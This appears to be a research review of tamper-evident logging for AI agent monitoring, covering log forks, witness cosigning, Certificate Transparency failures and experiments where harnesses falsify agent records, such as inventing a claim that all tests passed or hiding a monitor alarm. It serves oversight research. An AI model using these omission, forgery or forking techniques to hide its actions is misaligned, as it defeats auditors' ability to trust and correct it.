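The search tests are more useful to investigators who have already found a fork and need to compare the entries. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches for policy checks and 13 for delegated actions, with one relevant match in each case. Searching the eight-part records by field returned only the relevant event both times.

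### How much the recorder slows an agent

The full system took about 48 microseconds per event, about 27 more than the 20.3 microseconds for plain logging. The summary of the results incorrectly gives the 48-microsecond total as the increase. The 512 bytes per event are also a total, compared with 272 bytes for plain logging.

The median does not reflect the work at the end of each epoch. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was building the tree and signing a blockchain transaction. Spread over 100 events, that comes to roughly 0.3 milliseconds each, several times the median. In a real deployment, the recorder could do this work in the background. The measurement covers only preparation on the local machine, not the time the transaction takes to reach the blockchain.

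Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real coding-agent sessions totaling 38 events. The full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds. Even a simple tool call that reads a file or contacts a server usually takes much longer, so speed is not a serious argument against hashing and signing an agent's log.

### Designs that rely on witnesses

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packs each agent run into a signed file called a capsule. Each tenant (a customer organisation with its own signing key) has a separate log of its capsules. Independent witnesses cosign each checkpoint of that log to prevent forks, as Syta and colleagues proposed.

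Seyedkazemi Ardebili labels the software's witness component experimental, meaning that it works but its format may change. The tamper tests, however, covered only attacks on a finished capsule, not forks. The tests changed a recorded field, removed the seal and altered the timestamp, and verification failed in all three cases, as it should.

The system's stated assumptions are also hard to reconcile with its claimed protection against forks. They include that the log's operator and witnesses follow their protocols, which an operator that forks its log does not do. The protection may well be real, but it depends on the general theory of witnesses and on how many signatures the auditors require, and the experiments add no support for it.

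NovaFabric's own evaluation gives a good reason to test the witnesses directly. It uncovered six defects, several of which had caused no visible error. In one, an earlier set-up step had failed and left the server's database without tables. The server still accepted 41,774 uploads and reported success each time. It saved the capsules to disk but wrote no metadata. In another, the code that links a parent run to its child runs passed its unit tests, but the capsules never recorded the link.

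A witness with a similar fault, signing checkpoints without saving them, could let a fork through without either auditor seeing anything wrong.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) makes a more modest claim. The protocol keeps separate records of a decision, the instruction that follows it, its execution and the observed effect, so that nobody mistakes an order to stop an agent for proof that the agent stopped. At Witnessed, the highest of its three assurance levels, an independent party has signed the latest hash in the chain, the chain's length and the time. An auditor can then detect if the operator has cut off the end of the chain before that point.

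Abak states that this gives no global protection against forks, because a compromised witness can sign two conflicting versions. Catching that would take gossip, several witnesses whose signatures someone compares, or a public log with independent auditors. AIREP also lets each auditor decide which witness to accept, which brings back the problem of different witness lists.

AIREP's tests check whether software handles records as the specification requires. All 54 commands in the release check succeeded. An outside developer wrote an independent verifier that matched 17 of 18 expected results, and the project traced the remaining mismatch to an error in the expected answer. Such a verifier lets an auditor check a company's log without using the company's own software. Abak did not measure speed.

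### Designs that rely on comparing roots

In VCT, the chatbot system by Xing and colleagues, a user's laptop and phone compare the signed roots they received from the server, without outside witnesses. This is the simplest form of gossip, because the devices belong to one person and share a signing key, so there is no reason to doubt what either one reports.

Honest use of a chatbot can look like a fork when a user asks for a second answer, or when two devices continue the same conversation before exchanging updates. VCT keeps the two devices' versions as separate branches, so neither overwrites the other.

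This flexibility makes roots harder to compare. VCT's root changes whenever someone adds a message, starts a branch or deletes a conversation, and unlike a monitoring log's checkpoint, it has no entry count to match up. Chatting therefore has to stop and the devices have to fetch all updates before they compare roots. If the roots still differ, the devices report a fork.

A third party who later examines the evidence can't tell whether the devices did this. The published checking procedure accepts any two different roots as proof of a fork if both the user and the server signed them. But an honest server signs a new root after every message, so a user could submit genuine roots from Monday and Tuesday, and the procedure would wrongly treat them as proof of a fork. The server could defend itself by showing the valid steps that lead from one root to the other, but the procedure doesn't require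 them. For a monitoring log, this is a strong reason to include the number of entries in every signed checkpoint.

VCT also has a rule against out-of-date views. Suppose the laptop asks for updates at noon and the latest signed state it receives is from 11:50. If the server later delivers a message dated 11:55, the laptop rejects it, because the server should have included it at noon. If the clocks are reasonably accurate, an auditor could treat late entries in a monitoring log the same way, so that a company could not blame every missing alarm on a delay.

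The prototype's cryptographic operations took from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds. For 21 kilobytes of text, the security data added 0.9% to storage.

PunkGo, Zhang's system in *Right to History*, runs on the user's computer and records what agents do there. Zhang lists forking as a threat but leaves external comparison of roots to future work. PunkGo already exports signed checkpoints in the format that C2SP's witnesses use, so adding witnesses should be fairly easy.

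The abstract reports that adversarial testing confirmed all five of the system's guarantees. Zhang assigns the problem of forks to the guarantee that the root always matches the current log. Both branches of a fork satisfy this guarantee, so a successful test of it is no evidence against forks. The test consisted of ten inclusion proofs and one consistency proof covering the log's growth from ten events to fifteen.

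In another test, Zhang changed an event directly in the database, and the event's inclusion proof no longer matched the original root. As in the Agent Flight Recorder tests, the verifier still had that root. Someone with full control of the computer could rebuild the whole tree, but Zhang places that attack outside the threat model.

PunkGo took about 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled roughly 400 actions a second. Its time per action was longer than the Agent Flight Recorder's median, but the two ran on different machines, and PunkGo saves every event to a database and updates its checkpoint before continuing.

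| Source and design | Defence against forks | What the authors tested or measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues: Agent Flight Recorder | Roots on a public blockchain | Ten forks against published roots; edits, deletions and reorderings; speed |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili: NovaFabric | Witnesses cosign each tenant's log | Three kinds of tampering with a capsule, none of them a fork |
| Xing and colleagues: VCT | One user's devices compare signed roots | Speed and storage of a prototype |
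| Zhang: PunkGo | None yet, but exports checkpoints for an outside check | A direct edit, both kinds of proof, and speed; no fork |
| Abak: AIREP | A witness signs the latest hash, without global fork protection | Whether software follows the specification |

### The missing experiment

The measurements in these five papers show that hashing detects careless edits, that a verifier with a trusted root detects a fork, and that an agent's log can have both protections with little loss of speed. Only argument so far supports the claims that witnesses prevent forks in an agent's log and that a blockchain is the better choice for parties with no prior agreement.

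The argument for witnesses is strong because the counting rule is mathematically proven. Its assumptions are more doubtful in practice: witnesses must remember what they signed, auditors must use the same list of witnesses, and everyone must be referring to the same log. An experiment could test all three, but none of the five papers tests witnesses and anchoring against the same dishonest operator.

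Such an experiment could reuse the 10,000-event log and the ten fork positions. The attacker would play the company, with control of the recorder and its keys from the first event, and would win if two auditors accepted different histories. Three pairs of auditors would face it: one pair that emails each other roots, one that requires signatures from four of five witnesses, and one that reads anchors from a blockchain. The attacker should at least try the following:

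- sending both branches to the same witness at the same moment
- restoring one witness from an old backup
- giving the two auditors different log names or contract addresses
- holding back checkpoints until it has decided which history it prefers.

The experimenters could then count how often both auditors accept, and how many recent events the company can still rewrite before it has to commit to them. They should also run an honest company through crashes, restored backups and slow networks, and count the false accusations. Bindschaedler and colleagues had no false alarms, but they say key failures, congestion and reordered blockchain transactions could still undermine their guarantees.

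None of this would need a large budget. The Agent Flight Recorder prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python with a contract of about 30 lines, and the code for both it and NovaFabric is public. The hardest part would probably be finding attackers who didn't also design the defence.

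## Observation: Certificate Transparency and witness networks in use

Public certificate logs have been running for about ten years. Outsiders have recorded 23 failures in that time, a few of which left the same evidence as a deliberate fork. Witness networks are newer and mainly cosign logs of software releases. Browser makers plan to use similar cosignatures for website certificates from 2027.

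### What browsers check

When a certificate authority submits a new certificate, the log returns a signed promise to add it to the tree, typically within 24 hours. The authority usually builds this promise into the certificate, where browsers look for it. Treitz and Künnemann read the major browsers' policies and tested their behaviour. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require promises from two different log operators, and a third promise if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. Chrome and Firefox trust seven operators and Safari trusts eight. None of the three browsers requests an inclusion proof, so none checks whether the log added the certificate.

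The promise lets authorities issue certificates in seconds. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) points out that without it, a website would wait 12 hours on average for a new certificate if a log published one tree a day. But a dishonest authority working with two dishonest logs can get browsers to accept a forged certificate that appears in no tree. The logs don't have to fork their histories to do this, because each log shows everyone the same history, which omits the forged certificate.

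An attacker who controls two logs therefore has an easier way to cheat than forking them, so a small number of known forks is less reassuring than it looks.

Chrome partly closes this gap with random audits, which began in March 2021 according to *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022). For a small share of connections, Chrome checks whether Google already has a record of the promise, using a query that doesn't reveal exactly which promise it is checking. If Google should have a record but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate. For users who have chosen enhanced protection, Chrome uploads the sample straight away.

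An audit of this kind exposes a forged certificate only after a browser has accepted it. Educated Guesswork adds that a powerful attacker might block the victim's report, and that the arrangement relies on Google. Until April 2022, a year after the audits began, Chrome required that one of the promises come from a Google log.

Tong (2026) notes in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* that Chrome and Firefox stop enforcing Certificate Transparency once their list of trusted logs is more than 70 days old. This presumably keeps browsers that haven't been updated from rejecting every new certificate after the logs have changed. But it also lets an attacker turn off the check by blocking a browser's updates for ten weeks. An AI auditor who visits only a few companies a year can be stricter and refuse to start without a current list of witnesses.

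### Why browsers never gossiped

According to Educated Guesswork in December 2023, no browser was known to have ever implemented gossip, and Treitz and Künnemann still call it an academic proposal. The original specification called for clients to gossip but left the method to a separate document, which became a draft by Nordberg and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force eventually abandoned.

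Browsers have no way to find each other, and they have no checkpoints to exchange because they check logs' promises to include certificates without fetching checkpoints. A checkpoint would be of little use to a browser without an inclusion proof linking the certificate to it, and asking the log for that proof would reveal which site the user was visiting. Websites could have supplied the proofs, but several plans for this failed.

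Under one plan, browser makers would send every user the same checkpoints. A browser maker could lie, but it already controls the browser's software updates, so users would not have to trust anyone new. The plan stalled too, because websites still had no proofs to go with the checkpoints.

The organisations that read whole logs can gossip much more easily, and AI auditors resemble them more than they resemble browsers.

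No gossip scheme would work for users who are isolated from other users. Dahlberg (2026), in *Follow up from weekly meet*, gives the example of the iPhone in the San Bernardino case, which the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock with special software. The isolated phone could not have compared anything with other phones, but it could have checked cosignatures delivered with the software. An auditor who reads a company's log in a sealed room on its premises is in much the same position.

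### Twenty-three log failures

The best record of log failures is *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* by Andrew Ayer, who works on the certificate monitoring service Cert Spotter. It counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying a witness's checks to each kind of failure.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal | Would a witness have refused to sign? |
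|---|---|---|---|
| The log never added a certificate it had promised to add | 6 | 6 | No |
| The log added certificates late | 5 | 0 | No |
| The log was down for several days | 5 | 3 | No, but it would have seen checkpoints stop |
| The log signed inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 | Only if the next checkpoint didn't extend the last |
| An entry was inconsistent | 1 | 1 | No |
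| Someone compromised the signing key | 1 | 1 | Only if the thief signed a conflicting tree |

The four logs with inconsistent checkpoints signed statements that no correctly working log would sign. Dahlberg also lists split views among past log incidents. Ayer's list of causes contains one security compromise and no deliberate fork. Operators seem to fork their logs by accident sometimes, and an honest AI company could easily do the same.

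Six of the failures, and probably four more, came from logs that sign a promise first and merge the certificate into the tree later. If something breaks in between, the log may lose a certificate it has already promised to include. Another six came from what Ayer calls the "wrong storage model". Smaller numbers came from fragile configuration, manual administration and a lack of resources, and two came from cosmic rays.

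A monitoring log can avoid the most common cause by adding each event to the tree before the agent continues, as PunkGo does. Certificate logs respond before adding the entry, which is riskier, so that certificate authorities don't have to wait. An agent can usually wait a millisecond.

### A stolen key

On the evening of 2 May 2020, an intruder broke into the servers behind CT2, one of DigiCert's certificate logs. The intruder got in through a newly published flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. The next day, Rowley (2020) told a public mailing list in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that the break-in had exposed the log's signing key. The intruder apparently hadn't realised this and was using the machines to run other services.

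DigiCert made the log read-only the same day. DigiCert (2020) later said it did not believe anyone had misused the key, but advised authorities to replace any promise CT2 had signed after 5 p.m. on 2 May. The company had already been planning to shut the log down. Its other three logs ran on separate infrastructure and kept operating.

Detection took about a day, which is fast, but this intruder was conspicuous. An intruder who copied the key and left might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

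The 5 p.m. cut-off also has a weakness, because whoever holds a log's key chooses the time written in each promise. A thief could have dated a forged promise to the week before. A witness would have provided a firmer boundary, since its last cosignature before the break-in would have fixed which entries the log contained at that moment, and a thief with only the log's key couldn't have changed that.

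Chrome announced on 6 May that it would retire CT2. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, acknowledged that a stolen key might look worse than earlier incidents, but wrote that "Chrome cannot distinguish accidental misbehavior from intentional misbehavior." Chrome therefore requires promises from several logs, so that one bad log can't do much harm, and removes a bad log whatever the cause.

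### A flipped bit

A year later, DigiCert lost another log, Yeti 2022, because a single bit was wrong in the hash of one of its more than 65 million entries. The log had built the wrong hash into its tree, so every later root depended on it. The probable cause was a hardware error or a cosmic ray, according to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), a post on Ayer's blog, agwa.name.

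Yeti 2022 could still prove that each checkpoint extended the one before, but anyone who downloaded all the entries and rebuilt the root got a different root from the one the log had signed. Ayer's post of 9 July 2021 dates the bit flip to the previous week, so outsiders found and explained the fault within 11 days. The log could not recover, because correcting the hash would have contradicted checkpoints it had already signed, and keeping the hash would have required an entry that matched it, which nobody knows how to construct.

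A dishonest log might produce the same mismatch by putting one entry in the tree and showing people another. That explanation was very unlikely in this case because the hash differed from the correct one in only one of its 256 bits. The hashes of two different certificates typically differ in roughly half their bits, so swapping one certificate for another would have produced a much larger difference.

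This is a rare case in which outsiders could tell an accident from a lie. The entries were public, so anyone could hash the entry and count the bits that differed. If DigiCert had shown the entry only to one auditor under a non-disclosure agreement, everyone else would have had to take that auditor's word for it.

Witnesses would not have detected the problem and would have kept cosigning Yeti 2022, because they never receive entries and the log kept growing correctly.

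Ayer also reported a flipped bit in DigiCert's Nessie 2024 log on 9 May 2023. This error changed the public key inside a stored entry, and the signed tree included the damaged version. The log closed three weeks later. A monitoring log with similar damage might stay in use, because its operator could leave the bad entry in place and append a correction that every auditor would see.

Other faults took longer to surface. Oak 2022, a log that had moved to a new database on 9 December 2021, was giving a few entries timestamps that were days or weeks too late. The report *Oak 2022* (Gable, 2022), published 106 days after the move, described this as a previously undetected effect of the database change.

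Chrome retired several more DigiCert logs after database failures. DeBlasio (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, gave two weeks' notice after DigiCert reported the damage. Yeti 2025 followed in July 2025, when Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, cited unrecoverable errors.

Such losses rarely affect web users, because each certificate has promises from more than one log. But in May 2022, one website's certificate stopped meeting Chrome's rules a few weeks before it was due to expire. Ayer explained in *Retiring several Google CT logs in Chrome on 01 May 2022* (2022) that the certificate had promises from four logs, including CT2 and Yeti 2022, and that all four had since been retired.

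A regulator could copy Chrome's rule of removing a broken log whatever the cause, but copying the redundancy would be harder because a company that runs agents normally has only one log of what they did. If that log breaks, the company would have to start a new one from the last checkpoint that its witnesses cosigned, and explain to its auditors what happened to any later entries.

### Witnesses in operation

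Sigsum runs public logs of signed checksums, which let people check that a software release is the one its publisher logged. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the first policy the project recommends for production use. It lists two logs, run by the Swedish companies Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN, and three witnesses, run by those two companies and a third, Tillitis. All three companies have the same parent, which Rudberg acknowledges is a weakness.

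If the parent company is the threat, the counting rule has to treat the three as one witness. Separate machines still protect against a crash or a break-in at one of them.

Sigsum uses named policies to address the problem of auditors having different witness lists. The publisher of age, a file-encryption program, used to give users a block of text containing the right keys, and they could easily paste the wrong one. Now users type the name of a policy that comes with Sigsum's tools. The project never changes the policy behind a released name, and a new set of witnesses gets a new name. However, a file on the user's own machine can override a built-in policy of the same name, so AI auditors who adopt the idea should compare a hash of the policy as well as its name.

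The Go checksum database protects far more people. Go is a programming language whose users download ready-made code in modules. Google logs a hash of every module version its download service has seen, and the standard download command checks an inclusion proof for each module, as Valsorda explains in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*. Browsers do not check inclusion proofs. But an inclusion proof is valid on either branch of a fork, so the database also needs someone to watch its checkpoints.

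OmniWitness was the first network to do so. TrustFabric, a team at Google, developed the software, and several participants ran it. According to transparency.dev, it covered six kinds of log, including the Go database, Sigsum and Sigstore, a project that records software signatures. Even with six, the team had difficulty getting every witness to add new logs and install new software predictably.

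TrustFabric's next attempt was the ArmoredWitness, a small open-source device that a volunteer plugs in and leaves running. A public log records its firmware, so outsiders can check what the devices are running. Custodians hold 15 of them. But TrustFabric still operates the system, and transparency.dev counts TrustFabric as the only "reputational unit" behind all 15.

Witness Network addresses the configuration problem with a shared public list of logs, which participating witnesses load automatically. Valsorda used it to add witnesses to a directory of encryption keys. He proposed a three-line addition to the list containing the log's public key, a limit of 1,440 requests a day, and a contact address. A handful of witnesses loaded the entry. He chose three, run by TrustFabric, Mullvad and his own company Geomys, and set the software to require cosignatures from any two. Collecting them added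 less than a second.

Requiring signatures from two of three witnesses prevents a fork only if all three are honest, and Geomys runs both the directory and one of the witnesses. It could sign both branches and send a different one to each of the other two witnesses. The policy does protect users against a thief who steals the log's key but not Geomys's witness key, and Valsorda presents the directory as a demonstration. Still, the example shows how easily a log's operator can become one of the log's witnesses.

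Valsorda also describes a larger policy in which users accept cosignatures from any three of ten operators. To prevent a fork, the people who read the whole log must regularly obtain cosignatures from at least eight, by the rule for different thresholds, since 3 + 8 is greater than 10. Eight is enough only if all ten operators are honest. If one is dishonest, the readers would need nine.

The first version of Valsorda's code didn't check how old a checkpoint was when someone read through the log, so the server could have hidden recent entries by serving an old checkpoint. Checking the timestamps on the cosignatures fixed this in about 15 lines of code. If a specialist writing a tutorial on the subject can forget the age check, an AI company's engineers may well forget it too.

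In *The Navigli Staging Witness*, Geomys is unusually frank about what running a witness can involve. The witness runs the latest development version of its software in the same process as the company's test logs, and Geomys warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs". Its keys are ordinary files on an encrypted disk, which staff have to unlock by hand after every restart. Software monitors the uptime, but an outage doesn't page anyone. The witness refreshes its list of logs every 15 minutes and publishes live figures on requests and errors.

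| System | Witnesses | Who is behind them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigsum's production policy | 3 | Three companies with one parent | In production, February 2026 |
| ArmoredWitness | 15 devices | TrustFabric, with separate custodians | Operating |
| Geomys key directory | 3, any two required | TrustFabric, Mullvad and Geomys | Live demonstration on a test list |

These networks have more machines than independent organisations. None of the three systems in the table has the minimum of four independent witnesses needed to tolerate one dishonest witness.

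### The right quorum, counted wrongly

Even a well-chosen threshold fails if the software miscounts the logs. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* describes this flaw in a program that verifies Sigstore signatures. Users could require evidence from two or more logs, so that an attacker who had taken over one log would not succeed. But the program counted pieces of evidence without checking that they came from different logs.

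Suppose the user requires two logs. An attacker who controls one log forges entries at positions 10 and 11. The program verifies both entries, counts them as two logs, and accepts. Certificate logs had the same problem, because a certificate could contain several promises from one log, and each one counted.

Users had to install version 1.1.5 to fix the flaw, because no setting in the old version avoided it. Most ratings of its severity were 5.9 out of 10. Cosign, a widely used Sigstore tool, was unaffected because it required only one log anyway.

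For witnesses, this mistake would be worse than choosing too low a threshold. An auditor might require four signatures out of five and believe that two dishonest witnesses could do no harm, when a single witness could meet the requirement by signing four times. A tester can check for this easily by giving the auditor's program a checkpoint with one cosignature repeated four times and seeing whether the program rejects it. A second test should use four keys that belong to one operator, since a program that counts keys correctly may still count that operator as four witnesses.

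The opposite mistake is not checking signatures at all. During an outage, a log called Sabre issued promises with invalid signatures. A Feisty Duck newsletter reported that some certificate authorities put these promises into certificates for live websites without verifying them. An AI company should verify each cosignature as it arrives, while it can still ask another witness.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

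The largest planned use of cosignatures comes from an effort to protect the web against quantum computers. One common type of quantum-resistant signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a compact signature today (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Merkle Tree Certificates*). A certificate with one such signature from its authority and a signed promise from each of two logs would need 7,260 bytes for the signatures alone.

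At present, an authority signs a certificate and sends it to logs that other organisations run. Under their proposal, each authority keeps its own log and certifies a website by adding an entry to it. The authority then signs the new state of the log and asks outside cosigners to check that no existing entry has been changed or removed. The website's certificate consists of its entry, an inclusion proof and the cosignatures. Browsers will therefore check inclusion themselves, which they have never done under Certificate Transparency.

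An up-to-date browser can skip the signatures. Its maker checks selected states of each log in advance and sends their hashes to every user, so the website only has to supply an inclusion proof. This revives the old plan of having browser makers distribute checkpoints and adds the proofs it lacked.

The arrangement resembles a self-held monitoring log more closely than anything browsers use today does, because the party under scrutiny writes and signs the log. Unlike a self-held monitoring log, though, it has public entries.

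Chrome intends to ask for two signatures on an ordinary certificate of this kind. DeBlasio (2026) says in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* that one must come from the issuing authority and the other from a mirror, a cosigner that also keeps a full copy of the log. A different organisation must run the mirror. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* that Apple's rules require three cosignatures and limit validity to seven days.

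One mirror is not enough to prevent a fork, because a dishonest authority could send each branch to a different honest mirror. But each mirror publishes everything it holds, so anyone who reads both would find the forged certificate and could prove the fork. DeBlasio describes the aim as roughly the transparency certificates have now, where monitors can see every certificate, and one honest mirror is enough for that.

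This shortcut doesn't work for a monitoring log, because a mirror needs every entry and AI companies keep their logs confidential. Auditors therefore have to require enough signatures to rule out a fork from the start.

*Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) sets out what Chrome expects of operators in its test programme. Logs and mirrors should be available at least 99% of the time over any 30 days, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime. Most mirror checkpoints should be no more than a few minutes behind the authority's log. Chrome will query the servers continuously and check that each mirror gives a consistent, append-only view. Each participating authority must run a mirror that all the others can use.

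The 99% figure shows roughly what an AI company could expect from witnesses held to the same standard. If five witnesses fail independently and auditors require four signatures, the company could not get a valid checkpoint for about 42 minutes a month. If auditors required all five, that would rise to about 35 hours. Real outages often coincide, particularly among witnesses that run the same software. According to Transparency.dev, TrustFabric is building software for both the authorities' logs and the mirrors, so one bug could affect many operators at once.

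In late 2026 all this is still being tested. The working group's latest draft, IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), dates from July, and Chrome's current trial connections are backed by conventional certificates. SecurityWeek reports that Google will invite existing log operators to help start the public system in the first quarter of 2027 and expects to settle the rules for other authorities by the third quarter. Cloudflare plans to issue the new certificates from early 2027 and has applied to four browser and operating-system programmes, according to Zorz's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026).

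Google (2026) wants prospective certificate authorities to prove themselves first as mirrors. It also suggests that continuous outside monitoring could replace annual third-party audits. AI regulators might find the first idea more useful than the second. Continuous monitoring works for certificates because anyone can read the entries, whereas an AI company's log would still need an auditor with permission to read it.

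### Few public logs, many private ones

*Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) notes that five organisations run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates. A few browser makers decide which logs to accept. A browser maker can announce a log's retirement within days, and every certificate authority has to adapt. AI monitoring logs could number in the thousands, with one or more per company, and no single customer has comparable power over an operator.

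A large number of logs would also strain the witnesses. OmniWitness had trouble keeping its settings current even for a handful of logs. Witness Network's shared list scales much better, but the list is public, and some companies may not want competitors to see when they start a new log or how often they update it.

Public entries also attract far more scrutiny than private ones, but that scrutiny is patchy. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a well-known service run by Cloudflare, which is itself one of the five big log operators. Dahlberg uses the case to show how hard it is to keep a monitor properly configured.

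The lack of a proven malicious fork is weak evidence that nobody has tried one. People who download whole logs would probably notice a fork that affected them, and Ayer has found several faults that way. But they would find no trace of a fork aimed at a single browser, because the browser keeps no checkpoint and doesn't report what it received. Witnesses may also leave no public trace of a fork, because the protocol doesn't require them to report a checkpoint they refused.

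## Proof and experiment: events that never enter the log

Suppose the company in the two-auditor example gives up on forking and keeps a single log. It sends every checkpoint to five independent witnesses, and both auditors require four cosignatures. When the monitor's score reaches 0.91, the logging program writes nothing. Both auditors receive the same history, with valid signatures and proofs, but the alarm is missing from it.

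People who build tamper-evident logs know about this gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues, for instance, name completeness as something their recorder does not aim for.

### Two worlds with the same records

Zhao proved that an auditor cannot make up for events missing from the log by using the company's own records alone. The proof concerns claims such as "a person approved every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March". An audit rule reads the records and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

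In one world, the agent sent two such emails, a and b, both with approval, and the log contains both. In a second world, the agent also sent email c without approval, and the company left it out of the log. The log is the same in both worlds, so the rule has to return the same verdict. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

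Cryptography does not change this. The company signs the same two entries in both worlds, so the hash chain and root are also the same. A witness therefore receives the same checkpoint in both and cosigns it, and adding more witnesses does not help, even if all of them are honest. Zhao's corollary is that if an unlogged violation could leave every independent record unchanged, then signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the company's entries cannot justify "supported".

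The corollary applies only if email c leaves no trace in a record that someone else writes. If every outgoing email has to pass through a mail gateway outside the company's control, c appears in the gateway's log, and an auditor who reads that log can tell the two worlds apart.

An auditor needs less evidence to contradict the claim that an agent sent only permitted emails than to support it. One authenticated email contradicts the claim if no permission in the complete list covers it. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence about every email the agent could have sent.

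The proof's two main assumptions are that the company may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, and that the independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it. Letting the company invent actions would not help the auditor, because the records would then fit even more possible versions of what happened.

The second assumption is harder to satisfy. Zhao's examples of independent writers are a mail gateway and a permission server run by other teams at the same firm. That is enough if the auditor suspects the agent or the team that runs it, but not if the auditor suspects the company, because both teams answer to the same management and the gateway's log is then another self-held log.

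In Zhao's email case, the gateway's log lists four messages, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The gateway's log doesn't show who sent the extra message, so Zhao leaves the verdict on it undecided and recommends that the gateway record which program sends each email.

Zhao also treats a lost record as undecidable. If a storage migration destroys an hour of the permission server's log, the auditor cannot tell whether an email sent during that hour had approval, and reports the loss as a separate finding. This is fair to an honest company, but a dishonest one can escape a "contradicted" verdict by deliberately destroying the relevant record. An audit contract could discourage this by penalizing the loss itself.

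### How often readers notice a false record

A careful reader might still notice that a log looks wrong. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HEARSAY*, using the records of agent harnesses. A harness is the software that runs tools for a language model, and it usually writes the log too.

A language model first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from another vendor also found none. Three of the frameworks kept their own append-only audit log, and the other 13 had no such log.

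Five of the harnesses then ran 14 programming tasks twice each, for a total of 140 runs. Eight tasks were modelled on real production failures, and six came from a public benchmark of software bugs. Dai and colleagues altered 115 of the records, each in one place, by removing, changing or adding a message. They improved the alterations over five rounds, until a model that saw the original and altered copies side by side could no longer reliably pick the altered one. Three models and 20 people then judged the copies one at a time.

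| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five unaltered records. DeepSeek detected 80% of the added messages but only 22% of the removed ones. The same three models identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, so a reader can understand a log well and still be unable to tell whether it has been altered.

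In another test, the harness falsified its log while it was running. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and, in 14 others, added a sentence in which the model supposedly reported that every test had passed. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether each record was faithful. Claude caught all 14 of the invented sentences, and DeepSeek caught 11.

The omissions were different, because neither model could tell an incomplete record from an honest one. Claude called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. More capable models will probably get better at spotting invented text, but no reader can find an omission in a record that fits an honest run equally well.

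Zhao cites these 28 runs as showing that a hash chain flagged none of the false records and an outside log flagged all of them. Both figures match the results in *HEARSAY*. However, all 28 runs used one harness, aider, and all 14 inventions were the same sentence. The hash chain could not have flagged any of the false records, because it covered whatever the harness wrote, so its zero is best read as an illustration of Zhao's proof rather than a measured detection rate.

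### A second writer outside the harness

The outside log recorded activity at two points that a harness cannot avoid. A proxy copied every message between the harness and the model, and another program recorded every process the harness started and every file it changed. A script compared this log with the harness's record to find omissions, which were messages that appeared only in the outside log, and inventions or rewrites, which appeared only in the harness's record.

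In the fairest test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the comparison rules before starting 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for inventions flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In a separate check, the rules flagged every record that the script compared with the log of a different task, so leniency alone does not explain the lack of false alarms.

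In an earlier test, the script caught 109 of 115 altered records, but its false-alarm rate is less certain. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the proxy, so the script needs a list of exemptions. With only the exemptions named in advance, it flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. After Dai and colleagues read the results and added more exemptions, it flagged one. An auditor using the script on a company's own log format for the first time would probably get many false alarms.

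The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected them all and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. For this and a few other reasons, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from its GPT-5.5 records, affecting 19 of 28 runs, although every record looked complete. A missing entry is therefore not enough to show that someone hid it.

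To test the check against deliberate cheating, Dai and colleagues gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to insert one fabrication into each of 100 records. The original check caught all 65 fabrications that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine message from the same run. They finalized a corrected check before the second round, and it caught all 50 attempts in that round.

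A harness can also give the model false results. Dai and colleagues built one that changed a failing test result into a pass before the model saw it, so the false result went into the proxy's log too. The process log still had the test program's real exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 unaltered runs. The second writer of a monitoring log should therefore record what the agent did as well as what the agent and its tools reported.

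The overhead was small. The proxy added about a millisecond per model call, and the outside log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked.

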